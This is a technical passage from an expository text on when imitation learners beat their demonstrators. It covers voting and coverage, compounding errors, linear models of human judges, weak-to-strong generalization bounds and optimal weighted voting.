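Voting can only pick an answer that appears in the samples. An output with probability $p$ appears at least once in $N$ samples with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. At $p = 0.01$, about 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing it.

For the sequence vote, Huang and colleagues turn this into a coverage coefficient. If $y^*(x)$ is the most probable sequence for input $x$, the coefficient is

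$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

They prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns to sharpen a model from samples and their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $C$. Because $C$ is an average over inputs, a few difficult inputs can dominate it. If the top sequence has probability 1/2 on 99% of inputs and one in a million on the rest, $C$ is about 10,000.

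An answer vote can work with much less coverage of any particular sequence. Suppose 1,000 solutions lead to the right answer and each has a probability of 0.0005. Finding a particular solution would usually take thousands of samples, but half of all samples would reach the right answer.

Huang and colleagues found that, with 50 samples, most models produced a right answer at least once on most questions. This is weak evidence on the multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, where 50 random guesses would almost always include the right option, but stronger evidence on the mathematics problems.

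Coverage is also not sufficient, because the right answer can appear and still lose the vote to a more common wrong one. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) examined nine solutions per MATH-500 problem from each of two models. This happened on 6.6% of the problems for both models.

Training can build the sharpening into a model so that it no longer needs many samples. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes a method that raised single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 by up to 23.0 points. Because plain sampling from such a model already gives sharpened answers, anyone who finds that a model beats its demonstrators at temperature 1 should check whether it had this kind of training after imitation.

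### How often the consensus is right

On mathematics problems, the winning answer's share of the vote is a useful guide to whether that answer is right. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) pooled 1,493 votes, each over 32 solutions, from three small models. Their tests covered competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

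| Winning answer's share | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half | 875 | 41 | 96% |
| Less than half | 239 | 338 | 41% |

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in two base models. With 64 solutions per mathematics problem, the winning answer was much less accurate when few solutions agreed on it.

Agreement can be a much worse guide on hard science questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested Qwen and Llama on GPQA Diamond. On the questions where Qwen's answers agreed most, its winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama it was right 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where Llama's answers agreed least. GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so wrong answers coincide more easily than in open-ended mathematics. That doesn't explain why Llama did worse when its answers agreed more, and the paper leaves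 this as an open problem.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between agreement and correctness in all twelve combinations it tested, but none was above 0.6. GPT-4.1's agreement on GPQA averaged 89%, but its correlation with correctness was only 0.20. When agreement is high on nearly every question, it can't differ much between right and wrong answers.

A misconception that most demonstrators share will also produce a large majority, so the size of that majority is safe to use only after checking it against questions of the same type with known answers.

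### When to override the vote

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three ways of correcting a vote on 150 competition mathematics questions. Three open reasoning models each produced 16 solutions per question. The winning answer was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer appeared among the 16 in 87.7% of cases. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present only 43% of the time, so even a perfect judge choosing among the 16 could correct fewer than half the errors.

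The researchers then generated eight more responses and replaced the winning answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. The source of the new responses made a large difference:

- More reasoning from the same model rarely changed anything. When the rule required seven of the eight to agree, it never overrode the vote.
- Programs that the same model wrote to compute the answer did better. When six had to agree, they corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none.
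- Reasoning from a more accurate model corrected up to 9 errors per 100 cases. But the combination was never clearly better than using the more accurate model alone.

More samples from the same model mostly reproduce the same distribution, so they are unlikely to reverse a clear result. Programs can help because their errors differ from those of written reasoning, although the experiment doesn't establish that running the code causes the improvement. The evidence for programs is also limited at the strictest setting, where they changed the vote on only eight distinct questions.

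### When actions change what comes next

In games, driving and robot control, an imitator's action affects the situation it faces next. A perfect imitator would take only actions that some demonstrator has taken in the same situation, so it would reach only situations that a demonstrator could also have reached.

In practice, imitators make fitting errors. One mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstrator visited, where the training data gives no direct guidance. Further mistakes then become more likely, so errors compound.

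Suppose a task has $n$ steps worth one point each, and the imitator slips with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in familiar situations. In the worst case, it never recovers from a slip and scores nothing from then on. It earns the point for step $t$ only if it has made no slips up to and including that step, so its expected score is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} (1-\varepsilon)^t \;\ge\; n - \varepsilon\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

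The inequality follows from $(1-\varepsilon)^t \ge 1 - t\varepsilon$. When slips are rare, the loss grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each slip affected only its own step, the loss would be $\varepsilon n$.

This can erase a large gain at single steps. Suppose a demonstrator slips on 5% of 100 steps but always recovers at once, scoring 95. An imitator at low temperature slips on only 1% of steps, but its slips are unfamiliar and it never recovers, so it scores 63. To match the demonstrator, it would have to slip on only about 0.1% of steps.

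Long tasks can also magnify a gain in per-step accuracy. If any slip ruins the task, a demonstrator who slips on 5% of steps completes a 100-step task only 0.6% of the time, while an imitator that slips on 0.1% of steps completes it 90% of the time. The outcome depends on both how often the imitator makes errors and whether it can recover from them.

Demonstrations that include mistakes and recoveries can be more useful than flawless ones, because they cover situations that a flawless run never reaches. Another remedy is to let the imitator act, then ask the demonstrators what they would do in the situations it reaches. The successful model in the addition experiment by Sriraman and colleagues learned this way. This method requires access to the demonstrators, so it can't be used with a fixed set of recordings.

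Written text has the same structure, since each token becomes part of the input for the next. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues made Qwen3-4B-Base begin every solution with the word "Alright", its accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%. They also took a version of the model that had been trained further with rewards, and used its tokens at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' top choices differed. This raised accuracy to 18.4%, close to the further-trained version's 19.3%.

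Keeping the same opening word and using the base model's top token wherever the two disagreed gave only 14.7%. At these positions, the token vote mostly failed to select the better choice. A few steps can matter far more than the rest. In chess, for example, the gain from low temperatures comes mainly from a small number of positions. Average accuracy per step can therefore be misleading, and a fair comparison has to score the imitator and the demonstrators on complete tasks.

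## When the learner cannot copy every error

A learner with limited capacity, data or training time reproduces only part of what the demonstrators do. If the part it misses contains more error than knowledge, the learner can beat a demonstrator without lowering its sampling temperature.

### A linear model of a judge

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied learners that cannot copy every error. In a typical study, a judge predicts an outcome from a set of numbers called cues. For example, an admissions officer might predict students' grades from their test scores and school ratings. The researcher then fits a linear regression to the judge's predictions, which gives each cue a weight. The regression uses no real outcomes, so it only imitates the judge. But its predictions are always weighted sums of the cues, so it can't reproduce the effects of the judge's tiredness, or a rule that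 one score matters only when another is low.

The lens model, a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, shows when this helps. Let $Y_e$ be the outcome and $Y_s$ the judge's prediction, both scaled to have a variance of 1. Regressing each on the cues splits it into a linear part and a residual:

$$Y_e = \hat Y_e + \varepsilon_e \qquad\qquad Y_s = \hat Y_s + \varepsilon_s$$

Four correlations describe the situation:

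- $R_e$, between $Y_e$ and $\hat Y_e$, measures how well a linear rule can predict the outcome.
- $R_s$, between $Y_s$ and $\hat Y_s$, measures how closely the judge follows a linear rule. The literature calls it consistency.
- $G$, between $\hat Y_e$ and $\hat Y_s$, measures how well the judge's weights match the best ones.
- $C$, between $\varepsilon_e$ and $\varepsilon_s$, is positive when the judge's departures from a linear rule contain something true, such as a valid exception or a fact missing from the cues.

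The judge's validity, $r_a$, is the correlation between prediction and outcome. Regression residuals are uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the cues, so only the two linear parts and the two residuals contribute to it. The linear parts have standard deviations $R_e$ and $R_s$, and the residuals have $\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$. This gives the lens model equation:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

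The model of the judge predicts $\hat Y_s$, whose covariance with the outcome is $G R_e R_s$. Dividing by its standard deviation, $R_s$, gives the model's validity:

$$r_m = G R_e$$

The model's lead over the judge is therefore

$$r_m - r_a = G R_e (1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The model gains by removing the judge's inconsistency and loses whatever was valid in the judge's departures from the rule. If $R_s$ is below 1, the model wins exactly when

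$$C < \frac{G R_e}{\sqrt{1-R_e^2}}\sqrt{\frac{1-R_s}{1+R_s}}$$

Suppose $R_e = 0.6$, $R_s = 0.8$, $G = 0.8$ and $C = 0.1$. The model's validity is $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, and the judge's is $0.48 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 \approx 0.43$. With the other values fixed, the model's validity is higher than the judge's whenever $C$ is below 0.2.

Correlation ignores some errors, such as a judge's habit of predicting grades that are all ten points too high. If the judge predicts on the same scale as the outcome, squared error is a stricter measure. Writing $\sigma_e$ and $\sigma_s$ for the standard deviations of the residuals, the same reasoning gives

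$$\text{judge's error} - \text{model's error} = \sigma_s^2 - 2C\sigma_e\sigma_s$$

The model then beats its best demonstrator when $C < \sigma_s/(2\sigma_e)$, a threshold of 0.375 in the example. It still copies the ten-point bias, because a regression with a constant term can represent that bias perfectly.

### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested this on the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. The psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Each patient already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. Goldberg fitted a separate regression to each psychologist's ratings, then correlated both the ratings and the regression's predictions with the diagnoses.

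The models did better than 86% of the psychologists they imitated, but the average gain was small, from 0.28 to 0.31. Even the best linear formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached only 0.46.

The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and in one group of 181 the average clinician clearly beat the average model:

| Average clinician | All 861 patients | The group of 181 |
|---|---|---|
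| Linear predictability of the diagnosis, $R_e$ | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Consistency, $R_s$ | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Matching, $G$ | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Residual correlation, $C$ | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Clinician's validity | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Model's validity | 0.31 | 0.13 |

In that group, the clinicians' weights were poor and much of their skill lay in departures from the linear rule, which the models discarded.

Goldberg also tested the models on patients whose ratings had not been used to fit them. Models fitted to half of the patients still beat 86% of the clinicians on the other half. Models fitted to a tenth of the patients (86 patients) beat the clinicians in 72% of comparisons. In the group where the clinicians were most accurate, models fitted to only 33 patients won 62% of comparisons. Eleven weights are a lot to estimate from 33 ratings, so these models copied some of the noise.

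A judge's residual contains both random inconsistency and systematic departures from the linear rule, so the gain could come from removing either or both. With unlimited data, an unrestricted regression would also remove the random part, because it predicts the judge's average answer to each case, but only a restricted model removes the systematic part. Goldberg notes that, in many clinical tasks, a linear equation predicts a judge about as well as the judge's own repeated judgements do. This suggests that the residual is mostly random and that most of the gain comes from removing noise. The restriction still helps in practice, because a flexible model fitted to one rating per patient could reproduce every rating exactly, including the noise.

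A linear model of a person's judgments can outperform that person even when the correct rule isn't linear. Goldberg describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned a rule in which size, shape and colour interacted. After training, one participant had a validity of 0.84, while a linear model of that participant's answers reached 0.89.

### Later evidence on models of judges

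Bootstrapping means replacing a judge with a model of that judge. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined the theory with data from many studies and concluded that bootstrapping improves predictions slightly under almost any realistic conditions. If so, people can use the method even when they have no outcomes to check it against.

Two later meta-analyses support a modest average gain. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covers 259 sets of judgements from 78 papers, including many laboratory tasks. The average validity was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their models. The residual correlation averaged 0.13 when judges had to find or estimate the cues themselves and 0.03 when researchers supplied them. Using a model is therefore riskier when the judge can see information that nobody has recorded.

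*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) analyzes only realistic tasks in which judges got no feedback. Across 52 tasks from 35 studies, the average gain in validity was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. The text reports gains in 42 tasks, but the paper's listed results, rounded to two decimals, show 35 gains, six ties and 11 losses. The average gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the interval for experts ran from $-0.07$ to $0.10$. The evidence that a model beats an expert is therefore weaker than the overall average suggests.

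For the subset of studies with estimates corrected for measurement error and similar problems, the estimated gain is 0.23. That figure describes an idealised comparison, so someone deciding whether to use a model should expect a gain closer to 0.07.

### Students and weak teachers

When the demonstrator is itself a model, researchers call it the teacher and the imitator the student. Burns and colleagues (2023) trained a GPT-4-level student on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher, and the student made up a substantial part of the gap between the two levels. They called this weak-to-strong generalization.

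In most of the theory, the teacher gives a fixed numerical answer to each input. Its answers have no random inconsistency to remove, so lowering the temperature would have no effect. An unrestricted student with unlimited data would copy the teacher exactly, so the student can only do better if something prevents it from copying.

The simplest case is a student restricted to a linear class of functions that contains the truth. Let $f^*$ be the true function, $f_T$ the teacher and $f_S$ the student, and let $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ be the mean squared size of a function over the inputs. Training finds the function in the class closest to $f_T$. The leftover $f_T - f_S$ is therefore at right angles to every difference between functions in the class, including $f_S - f^*$. By Pythagoras' theorem,

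$$\lVert f_T - f^*\rVert^2 = \lVert f_S - f^*\rVert^2 + \lVert f_T - f_S\rVert^2$$

The student's gain equals its disagreement with the teacher. If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the student still disagrees with the teacher by 0.10 after training, the student's error is 0.15. Charikar and colleagues (2024) relate gain to disagreement in the same way for convex classes that contain the truth. If the class does not contain the truth, disagreement can also mean that the student has lost something the teacher knew, which $C$ represents in the lens model.

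Proofs of weak-to-strong generalization have used several kinds of obstacle to copying, one of which is a more capable student. Extra capacity alone would make copying easier, so these proofs usually also give the student different features, or ways of representing the inputs. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) summarise several such results in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. In one, by Dong and colleagues, the student inherits the teacher's noise along the directions their representations share but reduces it along the others.

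Stronger regularisation can also keep a student from copying its teacher's errors. Ridge regression, for example, penalises large weights. With unlimited data, it multiplies the teacher's component in a direction of variance $\lambda$ by $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty. At $\kappa = 0.1$, a component with $\lambda = 1$ keeps 91% of its size, while one with $\lambda = 0.01$ keeps 9%. This helps if the truth lies mostly in the high-variance directions and the teacher's errors lie in the others. Moniri and Hassani proved that such a student can compensate for a teacher with too little regularisation.

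Early stopping has a similar effect. A student that starts from zero and trains for time $t$ learns a fraction $1-e^{-\psi t}$ of a component whose learning rate is $\psi$. It learns the components with high rates first, so stopping early keeps them and leaves out most of the slow ones.

### A student with no advantage over its teacher

Zeinalpour and Najafi showed in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (September 2026) that none of these differences is necessary. Their student has the same capacity and training rule as its teacher, trains to convergence and has no explicit regularisation. It can still outperform the teacher if it sees a suitable number of examples.

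In this setting, the true label is a weighted sum of $p$ input coordinates. The teacher learns from $n$ examples with noisy labels, where $n$ is smaller than $p$. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and the training rule picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Because the teacher fits every label exactly, it also fits the noise.

The student gets $m$ new inputs, labelled by the teacher, and follows the same rule. If $m$ is at least $p$, it has enough equations to determine all $p$ weights, so it copies the teacher exactly and does no better. If $m$ is smaller, it keeps only the part of the teacher's weights that lies in the span of its own inputs.

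A student that sees only some inputs can avoid the teacher's error, depending on which inputs it sees. Suppose the true weights are 3 and 0, the teacher has learned 3 and 1, and the student learns the smallest weights that fit its data. A student that sees only the input $(1, 0)$ gets the label 3 and learns 3 and 0, which are the true weights. A student that sees only $(0, 1)$ gets the label 1 and learns 0 and 1, so it copies the teacher's error in the second weight and also gets the first weight wrong.

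Which of these is more likely depends on how the inputs vary. Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that the expected fraction retained is higher in directions where the inputs vary more, and that the fractions add up to $m$. No direction is kept or discarded completely. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, each direction keeps the same fraction, $m/p$. The student then loses truth and error in the same proportion, and Zeinalpour and Najafi find no gain.

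Their main theorem therefore assumes an uneven spectrum, in which the variance in direction $i$ is $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 1 and about 2.41. It also assumes noise in the teacher's labels and describes the limit as $p$ grows, with $p/n$ approaching a constant above 1. When $\alpha$ is at most 2, the student wins if $m/p$ is any fixed fraction below 1. When $\alpha$ is above 2, $m/p$ must also exceed a critical value.

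Their simulations, with $p = 400$ and $n = 200$, show how this works out at a finite size:

| Spectrum, $\alpha$ | Noise variance | Number of student examples at which the student wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | More than about 17 |
| 1.8 | 2 | Any number tested |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | More than about 38 |
| 2.2 | 2 | Up to 2, or more than about 29 |

The gain shrinks to zero as $m$ approaches 400. The table's figures are averages over many random problems, so a student can lose on a particular problem even when it wins on average.

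The result changes when the student and teacher each have their own random features and the labels contain no noise. To beat the teacher, the student must have more features, but having more does not guarantee a gain. In an example with 400 coordinates, 20 of which matter, the teacher has 16 features and the student has 320. Zeinalpour and Najafi's formulas predict a gain with about 45 to 143 examples, a loss with somewhat more, and another gain above about 650. The number of examples limits what the student can copy in the lower range of gains, and the number of features limits it in the upper range.

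### The quadratic limit

Removing a teacher's errors does not restore everything the teacher failed to learn. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the teacher's squared error is $L$, the student's is at least $\tfrac34 L^2$. This limit holds for many kinds of features and learning rules, including when the student's features are pretrained.

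It rests on these assumptions:

- Error is mean squared error, scaled so that always answering zero has an error of 1.
- The student starts from zero, and training brings each of its components some fraction of the way to the teacher's, between none and all of it. Ridge regression and early stopping on unlimited data both satisfy this.
- The teacher is "shrinkage optimal", which means that multiplying all its answers by a constant below 1 would not reduce its error. A teacher that has minimised its true error over a linear class satisfies this automatically.

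The proof is short for a teacher of that last kind. No rescaling can improve it, so $\langle f_T, f^*\rangle = \lVert f_T\rVert^2 = 1-L$, where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the average product of two functions. Each component of the student lies between zero and the teacher's, so $\langle f_S, f_T - f_S\rangle \ge 0$. Geometrically, this puts the student inside a ball whose diameter runs from zero to $f_T$. The ball has radius $\tfrac12\sqrt{1-L}$, and its centre is at a distance of $\tfrac12\sqrt{1+3L}$ from the truth. The student can get no closer to the truth than the nearest point of the ball:

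$$\lVert f_S - f^*\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac14\left(\sqrt{1+3L}-\sqrt{1-L}\right)^2 = \frac{4L^2}{\left(\sqrt{1+3L}+\sqrt{1-L}\right)^2} \;\ge\; \tfrac34 L^2$$

The last step holds because the squared sum in the denominator is at most $16/3$. For small $L$, the bound is close to $L^2$, so if the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's error is at least about 0.009.

Suppose the truth has components 1 and 0, and the teacher has learned 0.8 and 0.4. The teacher's error is $0.2^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.2$. A student that copies the first component and ignores the second has an error of $0.2^2 = 0.04$, the square of the teacher's. The student removes the spurious second component but cannot correct the first, which is still too small.

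The limit can fail if either of the less familiar assumptions is dropped. One is that the teacher is shrinkage optimal, meaning that scaling down its answers wouldn't reduce its error. Suppose the correct values are 1 and 0, but the teacher has learned 1 and 0.5. Its error is 0.25, and a student that copies only the first component has no error. This teacher isn't shrinkage optimal, because multiplying its answers by 0.8 would reduce its error to 0.2. The other assumption concerns the student's starting point. A student could also beat the limit if its starting point already included the correct answer, so the result covers pretrained features but not every pretrained model.

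The limit also depends on how error is measured. Wu and Sahai study classification with a teacher whose labels are close to random guesses, and find conditions under which the student still becomes almost perfect. A classifier only has to put each input on the right side of a boundary. For example, a student that always answers with a tenth of the true value has a squared error of 0.81 times the square of that value, but it gets every sign right.

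In October 2026, Oliveira and Paquette showed that a student can reach the quadratic limit up to a constant factor. Both the teacher and the student are two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer and a trained second layer. The teacher has limited width and minimises its error on the true function within that limit. The student is infinitely wide and learns from the teacher's answers, starting from zero and stopping early.

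The inputs are points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the true function is a single spherical harmonic, a wave-like pattern whose degree measures how complicated it is. If the degree is $k$ and the teacher has $d^\alpha$ units, with $\alpha > k$, the teacher's error is of order $d^{-(\alpha-k)}$ and the student's is of order $d^{-2(\alpha-k)}$. With 100 dimensions, a degree of 2 and a million units, the teacher's error is roughly 0.01 and the student's is roughly 0.0001, ignoring constants.

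This result depends on an unproved assumption that the networks' errors follow formulas derived for Gaussian features. Simulations in up to 28 dimensions matched the formulas closely.

### When longer training brings the errors back

An early-stopped student has to train long enough to learn the truth but not long enough to learn the teacher's errors. In the example with teacher components 0.8 and 0.4, suppose the student learns the genuine component at rate 1 and the spurious one at rate 0.1. Its error is then

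$$(0.2 + 0.8e^{-t})^2 + 0.16\,(1-e^{-0.1t})^2$$

| Training time | Error from the genuine component | Error from the spurious component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.244 | 0.001 | 0.246 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.017 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.104 |
| 50 | 0.040 | 0.158 | 0.198 |
| Unlimited | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

At time 1 the student is still worse than its teacher. Its error is lowest around time 4, at less than a third of the teacher's, and then the student slowly loses this advantage. If the spurious component were ten times slower to learn, the lowest total error would be about 0.041, almost exactly the square of the teacher's error.

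Oliveira and Paquette find the same pattern in their networks, where patterns of higher degree take much longer to learn. If the truth has degree 2 and the teacher has $d^5$ units, the errors are of the following orders:

| Student stops after learning patterns up to | Student's error | Teacher's error |
|---|---|---|
| Degree 1 | 1 | $d^{-3}$ |
| Degree 2 | $d^{-6}$ | $d^{-3}$ |
| Degree 4 | $d^{-5}$ | $d^{-3}$ |
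| Degree 6 | $d^{-3}$ | $d^{-3}$ |

The teacher's errors are concentrated in patterns near the limit of what it can represent. A student that trains long enough to learn those patterns also copies the errors.

When the truth mixes several patterns, one stopping time may not suit them all. Oliveira and Paquette consider a large degree-2 pattern plus a tiny degree-4 one, again with $d^5$ units. By the time the student has learned the degree-4 pattern, it has also copied the teacher's errors on the degree-2 one. Its best error is of order $d^{-5}$, although either pattern alone would allow a quadratic gain. With only $d^3$ units and a somewhat larger degree-4 pattern, the teacher can't represent that pattern at all, and no stopping time lets the student improve on the teacher's error by more than a constant factor.

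Choosing a good time to stop training requires some true answers or prior knowledge about which patterns are genuine. The teacher's labels aren't enough, because in these models the student's disagreement with its teacher keeps falling throughout training, so testing against more of the teacher's labels would always favour training longer.

More data can have the same effect as more training. In a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), cited by Zeinalpour and Najafi, adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually drove the student's gain towards zero, even when the student was much more capable than the teacher. The study did not establish why, but the result is consistent with the student becoming able to copy its teacher's errors.

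### Beating the best of several teachers

With several teachers, the student has to make up for learning from the weaker ones as well. Suppose it minimises squared error on equal numbers of labels from each teacher, so that it learns from their averaged answer. As in Cunningham's comparison, the error of the averaged answer is the average error $\bar L$ minus the spread $S$ of the teachers' answers. If the student's limitations remove a further amount $D$, it beats the best teacher exactly when

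$$S + D > \bar L - \min_i L_i$$

where $L_i$ is the error of teacher $i$. With errors of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.30, the average is 0.13 worse than the best. If the spread is 0.08, the student's limitations must remove more than another 0.05.

The quadratic limit can sometimes show in advance that a student can't beat the best teacher. Under the limit's assumptions, a student trained only on a teacher with an error of 0.3 has an error of at least 0.073, so it can't beat another teacher whose error is 0.05.

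The gain $D$ has to be measured on the averaged answer, because averaging may already have removed the errors that a restricted student would leave out. Goldberg's clinicians show this clearly:

| | Validity |
|---|---|
| Average clinician | 0.28 |
| Average model of one clinician | 0.31 |
| Model of the clinicians' averaged ratings | 0.33 |
| Clinicians' averaged ratings | 0.35 |
| Best clinician | 0.39 |
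| Best model of one clinician | 0.43 |

Modelling a typical clinician raised validity by 0.03, but modelling the clinicians' averaged ratings lowered it by 0.02. Averaging had already cancelled most of the random inconsistency, so the linear model mainly discarded valid judgement. A single linear model trained on all 29 clinicians would therefore do better than the average clinician but worse than the best one.

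The best individual model beat every clinician, including the third-ranked one it imitated. However, identifying that model required the true diagnoses. Goldberg looked for a way to choose a clinician without them, but neither a clinician's consistency nor their agreement with the group reliably predicted whose model would do best.

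## How to find the ceiling set by an ideal aggregate

The ceiling on denoising and selection depends on how much the learner knows about who gave each answer and how reliable they are.

### Five ways to combine the answers

Suppose that each demonstrator has one fixed answer to each question, so that an accuracy of 0.9 means being right on 90% of questions. Each of the following aggregates requires different knowledge:

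| Aggregate | What one must know besides the answers |
|---|---|
| Equal vote | Nothing |
| Skill-weighted vote | Who gave each answer, and each demonstrator's overall accuracy |
| Best demonstrator on each input, chosen beforehand | Each demonstrator's accuracy on each kind of input |
| Bayesian answer | How probable each pattern of answers is on each kind of input, for each possible right answer |
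| Best demonstrator on each input, chosen in hindsight | The right answer itself |

The Bayesian answer is the output with the highest expected reward given everything the demonstrators said. If only a right answer earns a reward, it is the output $y$ that maximises

$$P(Y = y \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_k)$$

where $Y$ is the right answer and $y_i$ is demonstrator $i$'s answer. No rule that uses the same information can have a higher average score, because this one makes the best choice for every possible pattern of answers. It is therefore at least as good as the first three aggregates in the table, and as any single demonstrator.

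The others are harder to rank. The table gives their scores on yes-or-no questions in four cases. In the first two, the demonstrators err independently and are equally accurate on every kind of question. The third is the running example, in which A, B and C are each weak on a different kind of question. The fourth is the modified version, in which A and B are weak on the same kind.

| | Accuracies 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | Accuracies 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | Running example | A and B share a weak kind |
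|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single demonstrator | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Equal vote | 0.79 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Skill-weighted vote | 0.90 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Best on each input, beforehand | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Bayesian answer | 0.90 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |
| Best on each input, in hindsight | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |

The equal vote can do better or worse than the best demonstrator, and the skill-weighted vote can do better or worse than choosing the best demonstrator for each input beforehand.

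Cunningham's super-strong benchmark is the score from choosing, in hindsight, the best answer anyone gave to each question. It is often unattainable. If two people always disagree on yes-or-no questions, one of them is always right, so the benchmark is 1 even if both are flipping coins. It also isn't an upper limit. If the only person answering is wrong about every yes-or-no question, the benchmark is 0, but a Bayesian who knows this can reverse every answer and score 1.

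### The optimal weights for yes-or-no questions

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, and demonstrator $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. Let $A$ be the set of demonstrators who say "yes" and $B$ the set who say "no". Bayes' rule gives the odds that "yes" is right:

$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{answers})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{answers})} = \prod_{i \in A} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;\prod_{i \in B} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

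Each "yes" multiplies the odds by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and each "no" divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote. "Yes" is more likely to be right exactly when

$$\sum_{i \in A} w_i > \sum_{i \in B} w_i, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

This result comes from Nitzan and Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) restates it for combining several models' predictions. Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

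A demonstrator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five of the weaker demonstrators have a combined weight of 2.03, so they can't outvote the stronger one, but six have a combined weight of 2.43 and can. With three demonstrators who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the optimal vote therefore always follows the best one and is right 90% of the time, which is no gain even though their errors are independent.

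If everyone is right more than half the time and demonstrator 1 is the most accurate, the optimal vote beats that demonstrator exactly when

$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} < \prod_{i \ge 2} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

If the inequality fails, overruling demonstrator 1 doesn't improve accuracy, even when all the others disagree with it. Accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 satisfy the inequality, because demonstrator 1's odds of being right (9) are less than the product of the other two's odds (4 × 4 = 16). The vote then has an accuracy of 0.93.

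Barely satisfying the inequality raises the score very little. With one demonstrator at 0.9 and six at 0.6, the optimal rule overrules the best demonstrator only when all six disagree, which raises the score from 0.900 to 0.901. With thirty at 0.6 instead of six, the optimal rule scores 0.94, while an equal vote only about matches the best demonstrator.

With more independent demonstrators, an ideal aggregate is more likely to beat the best one, but an equal vote rarely achieves the full gain. Berend and Sapir's *Between the expert and majority rules* reproduces simulations in which each voter's accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1. With three voters, following the best one was optimal 67.5% of the time, and an equal vote was optimal the other 32.5%. With five voters, following the best one was optimal 19.9% of the time and an equal vote 2.2%, and in most cases the best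 rule gave the voters unequal weights.

For large groups, Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, prove that the error of the optimal vote is at most $e^{-\Phi/2}$, where

$$\Phi = \sum_i \left(p_i - \tfrac12\right) \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

They also prove a lower bound showing that the error approaches zero only if $\Phi$ grows without limit. A demonstrator with accuracy 0.9 adds 0.88 to $\Phi$, about as much as 22 demonstrators with accuracy 0.6, who add 0.04 each.

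Weak demonstrators count for more when there are many ways to be wrong. With $m$ options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the same derivation gives

$$w_i = \ln\frac{(m-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i}$$

With six options, the weights at accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 are 3.81 and 2.01. Two weak demonstrators who give the same answer now outweigh the strong one, because they would rarely agree on a wrong answer by chance. The optimal vote of all three scores 0.907, slightly better than the strong demonstrator's 0.9, whereas the same accuracies gave no gain on yes-or-no questions.

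### Estimating skill from a track record

In practice, the true accuracies are unknown and have to be estimated. If demonstrator $i$ got $k_i$ of $m_i$ test questions right, putting the obvious estimate, $k_i/m_i$, into the formula would give infinite weight to anyone who got five out of five, and that person could overrule everyone else.

Berend and Kontorovich avoid this by starting with a prior belief about accuracy. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the best weight is

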